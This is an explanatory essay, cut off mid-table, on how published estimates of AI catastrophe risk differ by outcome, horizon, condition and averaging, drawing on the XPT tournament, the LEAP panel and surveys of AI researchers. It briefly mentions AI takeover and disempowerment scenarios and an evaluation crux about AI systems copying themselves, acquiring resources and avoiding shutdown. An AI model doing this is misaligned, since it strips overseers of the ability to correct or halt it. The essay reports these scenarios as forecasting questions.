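# Where published estimates of AI catastrophe cluster, and which of them model uncertainty would move

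## What a published AI catastrophe probability states

AI researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster on a comparable scale. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), for "probability of doom", and the published figures vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Their median, or middle answer, for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and found a median of 5% for extinction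 or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at any date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists a personal estimate of above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The last figure is at least 250 times the first, partly because these people disagree about AI and partly because they were answering different questions.

All three numbers are degrees of belief. If you draw many times from an urn of 400 white balls and 600 black ones, about 40% of the draws will be white. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this example of a measured frequency in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. By contrast, nobody can repeat the twenty-first century many times and count how often people die out. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the XPT's estimates as subjective probabilities in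 the title of their journal paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

A degree of belief can still be good or bad. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an outsider can check this for elections or impeachments. But an outsider can't tell from the number how much the forecaster knows. Alexander illustrates this with a coin. The right probability of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for one you suspect is biased without knowing which way.

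Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability loses too much information. For example, suppose a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. One visible side in three has a star, so 1/3 is a fair guess at the probability of rolling one. Lohn would also report that one side in six definitely has a star, which he calls Belief, and that up to four in six could, which he calls Plausibility. Similarly, a 25% chance of extinction could come from someone whose evidence is worth 0.25 for it and 0.75 against, with no ignorance, or from someone with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown. Lohn recommends that people keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Alexander would probably not object, since he tells people who want to know how much thought went into a number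 to ask.

### Outcome, horizon and condition

Two estimates are comparable only if they share an outcome, a horizon (the date by which the outcome must occur) and a condition (what the forecaster assumes). Many p(doom) figures have neither an objective measure nor a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions testable by giving each one both.

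In the XPT, a *catastrophe* was an event in which ">10% of humans die within 5 years". That is more than 800 million deaths, though most people could survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word more loosely, applying it once a risk affects about a tenth of the world's population, and its examples include mass unemployment. For *extinction*, the XPT organisers asked whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". *Disempowerment* means a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. The survey by Grace and colleagues combined it with extinction in a single question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An outcome in which machines take charge but keep humans around would therefore count in the survey but not in the XPT tournament.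 *Existential catastrophe* covers both extinction and disempowerment. Hadshar cites the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential".

Time horizons vary just as much. Some people give estimates for the next ten years; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith chose 2070, the XPT organisers chose 2100, and the main question in the survey of AI researchers had no end date. A later deadline cannot lower a consistent forecaster's probability, because anything that happens by 2050 will also have happened by 2100. People sometimes change the deadline when they repeat an estimate. Shendruk quotes a researcher's September 2026 figure for "the next decade", then a few lines later restates it as a figure for 2030, about six years too early.

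The condition is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of extinction if human-level AI arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives in time. If there is no other route to extinction by AI, their unconditional estimate is 5%, and a journalist could quote either number. After the XPT, its organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, though the second question was not limited to extinction by AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey begun in 2025. Experts gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses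 the best humans.

The table gives medians from these two projects. In each row the same group answers twice and one thing changes.

| What changes | Who answered, and when | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38%: extinction by 2100 | 2.13%: catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 |
| Horizon | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.03%: extinction by 2050 | 0.38%: extinction by 2100 | 13 |
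| Condition | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 2%: catastrophe by 2100, slow AI progress | 10%: catastrophe by 2100, rapid AI progress | 5 |

Changing both the outcome and the time horizon can nearly eliminate a large disagreement. In a follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. Lohn gives their estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 as 25% and 0.1% respectively, a factor of 250. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also reports their medians for a broader outcome (a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction) over the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

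Wording does not always affect the answers so strongly. When Grace and colleagues limited the extinction-or-disempowerment question to the next 100 years and put it to different respondents, the median stayed at 5%. The researchers surveyed may expect that anything so drastic would happen within a century anyway, or they may have answered the general idea and paid little attention to the deadline.

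### Medians, means and odds

Most published group figures are medians or means, and the choice between them matters a great deal for this subject. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 4%, 5% and 10%, the median (the middle answer) and the mean (the sum divided by five) would both be 4%. If the most worried person answered 90% instead of 10%, the median would still be 4%, but the mean would rise to 20%, at least four times what any of the other four people answered.

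Percentiles describe the spread of the answers. A quarter of the answers are at or below the 25th percentile, half are at or below the 50th, which is the median, and three quarters are at or below the 75th. With five answers, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the second and fourth lowest, here 1% and 5%. The 90% answer does not affect them either.

Real answers are lopsided in this way. In the survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Neither is the single correct summary. The median is the middle respondent's answer. Someone who gave every respondent's answer equal weight would arrive at the mean, which is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

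Differences between small probabilities are also easy to misjudge. A 1% risk is ten times a 0.1% risk, even though the gap between them is less than one percentage point, smaller than the gap between 5% and 6%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a reduction of a full point saves more than eighty million.

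Odds make such differences easier to see. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is 1 to 99 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Odds also help with high probabilities, where 95% (19 to 1) and 99% (99 to 1) look close even though the chance of survival is five times as high at 95%.

The question format affects people's answers. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by the XPT's organisers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen example odds for other unlikely events.

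### Estimates that include their own doubts, and estimates that do not

Some published probabilities are *argument-based estimates*. The author lists the steps that lead to disaster, gives each a probability, and multiplies them, so three steps at 50% each give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% by 2070 comes from a longer chain of this sort. Such an estimate is valid only if the argument is sound. Multiplying the probabilities will not show whether the author left out a route to disaster or misjudged how the steps depend on each other.

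An *all-things-considered estimate* is what a forecaster believes after allowing for possible mistakes in their first assessment. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the error-proneness of a first assessment must be factored into our "all-things-considered probability assignments". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a model cannot supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so the forecaster has to use judgement rather than a formula.

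The model-uncertainty correction averages an estimate with a fallback probability, which is the probability you would hold if the argument behind the estimate were wrong. The more likely the argument is to fail, the more weight the fallback gets. The correction applies to argument-based estimates because they leave out the chance that the argument fails. All-things-considered estimates already include that chance, so correcting them would count the same doubt twice.

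Forecasters seldom say whether their numbers are all-things-considered estimates or reflect only their own reasoning. Tournament and survey questions usually ask for a probability without prescribing an argument, so it is natural to read the answers as all-things-considered, but the wording doesn't require respondents to discount their own reasoning.

### The objection that the numbers rest on no data

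In September 2026 the general press took up an old complaint that these figures are guesswork. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had written on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) carried the warning that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds", and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calling such estimates wild guesses. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise, when no field has a track record of predicting this event.

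Shendruk was drawing on a fuller argument by Narayanan and Kapoor. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, deduction or personal judgement. Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. For AI extinction, the possible comparisons are events like animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Astronomers can also use deduction, because physics connects the many small asteroid impacts on record to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and governance. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

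Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record would not make the judgement trustworthy. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million predictions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead. Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths, which observers can check. Those checks would expose a forecaster who is wrong about AI harms in general, but not one who is wrong only about the most extreme disasters.

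The usual reply is that people who refuse to name a probability still imply one. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the risk "negligible", which is a vaguer forecast. Decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a government weighs costs against expected benefits and turns down a $10 billion precaution that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion loss. It is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 0.1%, even if no official has stated that number.

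Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one can attach probabilities to unique events. They object only to relying on such probabilities in public policy, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They also distrust cost-benefit analyses in which one enormous loss outweighs everything else, and want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks in response, "what range?" A government that plans for anything up to 1% and ignores 10% has judged how likely 10% is to be right, with no more data than the forecasters have for their own judgements.

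## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk, but organisers can try to improve forecasts by choosing forecasters carefully, paying them to think and having them argue with people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute did all of this in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained why in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that experts and forecasters might both be wrong, but that policy debates need a reference set of probabilities so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than that.

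### How the tournament worked

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. One of the institute's web pages, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swaps these numbers, and the mistaken figure of 80 superforecasters also appears elsewhere. That figure can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The rest included nuclear weapons specialists and about 15 people who study existential risk in general.

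An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards people whose predictions come true. That works for a question about next year, but forecasters would have to wait too long for a reward on a question about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 proposal by Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, addressed this problem and called for a new generation of tournaments. For the long-range questions, the XPT organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what other participants would answer, and the organisers scored the second prediction. If the others have thought hard about a question, the best way to predict their answers is to think hard about it yourself. However, the method rewards people for knowing the consensus, which could be wrong. The organisers also offered bonuses to people who combined good predictions of others' answers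 with persuasive written arguments.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online groups, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate. Finally, everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Comparing the early and late forecasts would show whether the other camp's arguments had changed anyone's mind.

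Some participants described taking part in comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the results. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant thought comment threads might be inadequate for such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

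### The medians and the spread around them

These are the median answers for AI. As before, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
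| Extinction from AI | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts gave higher estimates on every question. Their median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. The ratio is much larger for nearer dates. For extinction by 2030 it is 200, although both groups thought this very unlikely and their medians differed by only 0.02 percentage points.

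Both the experts and the superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would usually fall short of human extinction. The experts' median estimate was 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction was less than a fifth of their median for catastrophe. A ratio of two medians can't be treated as any individual's belief, but it is a fair indication of what each group thought. So a headline that reports the experts' 12% as the chance of human extinction overstates their estimate by a factor of four.

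AI was also where the two groups disagreed most. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, they were closest on nuclear war. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. These are quite different threats, so some of the variation in estimates probably comes from how a person thinks about disasters in general.

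The medians hide a huge spread. For *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the analyst took the 163 answers to the question about extinction from AI by 2100, pooling superforecasters with experts of every kind. After setting aside seven answers of exactly zero, the analyst converted the rest into a risk per year. The 5th percentile was 1.21 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 that adds up to about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, or roughly one in a million. This is a fraction, and anyone who reads it as a percentage will make the risk a hundred times too small. The 95th percentile was 0.593% a year, and the calculation there has to allow for compounding:

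1 − (1 − 0.00593)⁷⁸ ≈ 0.37

One participant in twenty gave 37% or more, and one in twenty gave about one in a million or less, even excluding answers of zero. The first figure is roughly 400,000 times the second. The highest answer was about 92%, and the lowest above zero was about one in a hundred billion.

The spread is nearly as wide within each group. The highest and lowest non-zero answers from superforecasters differ by a factor of around 100 billion. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower. The eightfold difference between the group medians is small by comparison. Knowing only that someone is an AI expert, you can't predict their answer to within a factor of ten.

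The choice of average matters, but much less than the choice of whom to believe. The pooled median annual risk corresponds to about 1% by 2100, the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers) to about 0.4%, and the arithmetic mean to about 9%. The annual risk differs by a factor of about 22 between the two means, and by a factor of 489,000 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers.

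Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters. A literal zero would mean that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is a strange position for someone skilled at updating. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother writing down. The analyst left the zeros out because even one makes a geometric mean zero, though they barely affect a median.

The way the question was asked may also have affected the estimates. In the institute's separate experiment on college graduates, the wording and the examples shifted answers by nearly six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought tournament participants would be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Someone replied that even if the effect on superforecasters were only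 three orders of magnitude, it would swamp the difference between the groups. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on superforecasters. The organisers' reading material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which could have pulled the experts towards that figure. But the superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so if the list had an anchoring effect, it didn't keep everyone near 5%.

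The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the AI experts partly because they didn't expect advanced AI to arrive soon. In 2022 they gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, exists. Their median for extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%, when they assumed advanced AI by 2070. Timing can't account for the whole gap, because that 1% covers extinction from any cause and is still only a third of what the AI experts gave for AI alone, with no assumption about when it arrives.

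### Why the arguments changed so few minds

Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other, despite four months of discussion and financial incentives to persuade others. They find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for support for their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As evidence, they point out that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

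The worried participants' forecasts are weaker evidence than their misjudgment of other people's views. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give unremarkable forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgment is harder to excuse, since it shows that these participants hadn't understood how unusual their own views were.

The institute also found that the people best at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate, because most participants gave low estimates, and anyone who shared the majority view could predict the majority's answers by assuming others agreed with them.

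Selection may explain part of the original gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk, and an AI researcher who had never thought about the subject would have had little reason to continue. One commenter on the results suspected that personality also mattered. Superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby, but an expert who agrees to spend months debating existential risk is probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. This is speculation, although it is consistent with the experts' high dropout rate.

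In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Rosenberg (2025) published the results in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The participants' main job was to look for *cruxes*, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about existential catastrophe by 2100. A good crux has an uncertain answer that bears on extinction, because a result everyone expects won't change anyone's mind, and neither will an irrelevant surprise. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

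The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them only fell from 250 to about 170. The participants' own answers implied that learning the answer to one of the top crux questions would narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

Those figures cover only extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy or population stayed tiny for at least a million years. If machines took over, ran a booming economy and kept some people alive, that would not count, although it would be an existential catastrophe on Toby Ord's definition. One reader with a high estimate of AI risk thought the institute's wording covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from an AI takeover. Both the worried group and the sceptics might therefore have given higher numbers for permanent disempowerment.

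The two camps in the collaboration disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. Similarly, the participants most and least worried about AI in the XPT had agreed to a surprising extent on 45 short-range indicators. The camps also started from different comparisons. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction is unlikely. The worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

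The worried participants were also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. More discussion of AI won't easily settle this disagreement. A sceptic can follow every step, fail to find a mistake and still think there probably is one, because clever arguments about unprecedented events have a poor record. The sceptics had in effect already lowered their estimates to allow for the chance that the argument was wrong.

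The two camps came much closer on the broader question about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) makes this its main point, noting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. For them, the disagreement is largely about how soon it could happen. The timing matters a great deal, because a society with several centuries to prepare can do things that one with twenty years can't.

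### Who was more accurate by 2025

The obvious way to choose between the groups is to see which has been right so far. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute graded the forecasts and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores overall, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

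The groups differed more in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters had given it | Experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
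| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. That isn't enough to conclude that the experts deserve more trust about extinction.

These four results are not independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed all of them. In climate technology, the experts' greater optimism about progress made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million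 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields may expect their own technology to move fast, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for carbon capture.

A forecast about extinction depends on more than benchmark progress. Someone could have predicted the Olympiad medal perfectly and still be wrong about whether very capable AI would try to kill anyone, or whether people could stop it. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of progress. Their own conditional forecast suggests that correcting only that error would raise their extinction estimate, but not necessarily to the experts' 3%.

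The institute also compared each tournament participant's short-range accuracy with their long-range risk forecasts and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Among members of the public, however, more accurate forecasters tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI and there was little variation in forecasters' accuracy for anything to correlate with. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A "no change" rule would put the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and it would appear perfectly accurate until extinction happened.

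Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to quote group medians rather than individual forecasts. But the median doesn't help when the whole group makes the same mistake, as it did on the AI questions.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

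### What experts said in 2026

The XPT forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The best source for current views is LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP does not include the months of debate that the XPT did.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists gave the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT: over some five-year period, more than a tenth of those living when it began would have to die. They answered for the world as they expect it to develop and for the scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

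The unconditional medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which presents them alongside forecasts made by AI models.

| Who answered, and when | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
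| Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress raises the experts' median fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold for 2030. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is riskier because governments and others have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, with some expecting smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

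The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, that share was about 30%. Some panellists found it hard to separate AI risk from other risks because AI is becoming involved in so much that they struggled to imagine a nuclear war or pandemic without it. Others considered nuclear war and pandemics substantial dangers even without AI. The definition of an AI catastrophe requires AI to be the direct cause, but a panellist's answer could change a lot depending on how they classify a war that an AI system helped to start.

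The median expert now gives a lower probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 than the XPT's AI experts did in 2022, despite AI's progress since then. The estimate for 2100 is 5%, compared with 12% in the XPT, and the estimate for 2050 is 2%, compared with 5%. The estimate for 2030 has hardly changed, at 0.3% compared with 0.35%, although the later panel was looking only four and a half years ahead and the earlier one eight.

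The outcome is almost the same in both projects, but the forecasters are different. The XPT median came from 30 AI specialists recruited for a tournament about existential risk, whereas LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers. The XPT experts also gave a higher probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, at 20% compared with 10% from the LEAP experts. The world is unlikely to have become that much safer since 2022, so the most likely explanation is that the institute asked a less worried group of people. LEAP's lower estimate is therefore poor evidence that experts have become less worried, but it is better evidence of what a broad range of experts think.

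Superforecasters have raised at least their estimates of how fast AI will progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the previous wave, in which the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median year if it happens. That implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%), about double what the XPT superforecasters gave for Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists, though the two questions have different definitions and judges. Panellists also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings rose by 0.39 of a point and experts' by 0.20, which left the two groups fairly close together.

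For the catastrophe question, the text of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the ninth wave gives medians only for experts. It gives answers from both experts and superforecasters for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, experts at 62%, and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Superforecasters are clearly not reluctant in general to predict that AI will do harm. If they still give lower odds than AI experts for the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, it will be because they doubt that the harm can grow that large.

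LEAP's experts also gave unconditional forecasts in 2026, so readers who want a single risk figure don't need to calculate one by weighting LEAP's scenarios by their likelihood. LEAP's early figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030 would not work as a weight, because it is the share of the panel that experts predicted would say, in 2030, that rapid progress was the closest match to what had happened. The institute first reported it as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its wording in November 2025 after critics pointed out the error in comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

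A different 2026 panel appears far more alarmed, but it used a broad definition of "catastrophic". For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years. According to the researchers' summary post, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or other harms, so a software failure that cost more than $100 billion would count even if nobody died.

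LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a fairer comparison. Its experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, which is the same order of magnitude as the MIT panel's answer for a single kind of risk. Taken together, the MIT answers are still higher. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, but they would have to overlap almost completely to bring the total down to 16%.

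The last row of the table above comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the project with AI forecasters that Harford described. Each week, each of four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits a probability with a short explanation. The institute then takes the median. In September 2026 the median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure and almost the same as the XPT AI experts' figure from four years earlier. For 2050 the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a narrow spread compared with that of human forecasters.

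The institute takes these forecasts seriously because in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That is good evidence of accuracy on questions that will be answered soon. It is weaker evidence for 2100, as is the superforecasters' own record, because in the XPT short-range accuracy had no clear connection with how much risk a person saw. The agreement among the four models doesn't add much either, because their forecasts are far from independent. The models learned from much of the same text and can look up the same published estimates, including the ones in this table.

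## Surveys of AI researchers and of people who work on AI risk

Only about 30 AI specialists took part in the XPT, and they had volunteered to spend months debating existential risk. A 15-minute questionnaire can reach thousands of researchers, including many who have hardly thought about the subject. The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

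The latest published answers date from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace and colleagues posted a preprint in January 2024, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish the paper until October 2025, so a figure with a 2025 citation reflects opinion from 2023. The 2024 results do not seem to have appeared. The *FAQ* that Grace wrote for AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, still described them as "coming soon" in June 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts.

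### Who answered

To find participants, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* or at one of five major AI conferences. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

This method meant the survey team didn't have to decide who counted as an expert. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that publishing at a leading conference doesn't make someone good at predicting the future. And only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people.

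A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. To make this less likely, the researchers described the topic in their invitation as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk. They also paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. In an earlier pilot, the group offered this payment replied at a substantially higher rate than the group that wasn't.

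Afterwards they looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Women, much-cited authors and people working in industry were all less likely to reply. For instance, the share of people from industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. The shortfall from industry probably had little effect on the risk estimates, because the median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and their median was 10%, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly higher estimate.

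### The answers to four questions

Nearly every respondent estimated the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed such machines would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any differences in the answers come from the wording or from chance.

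| Question, October 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
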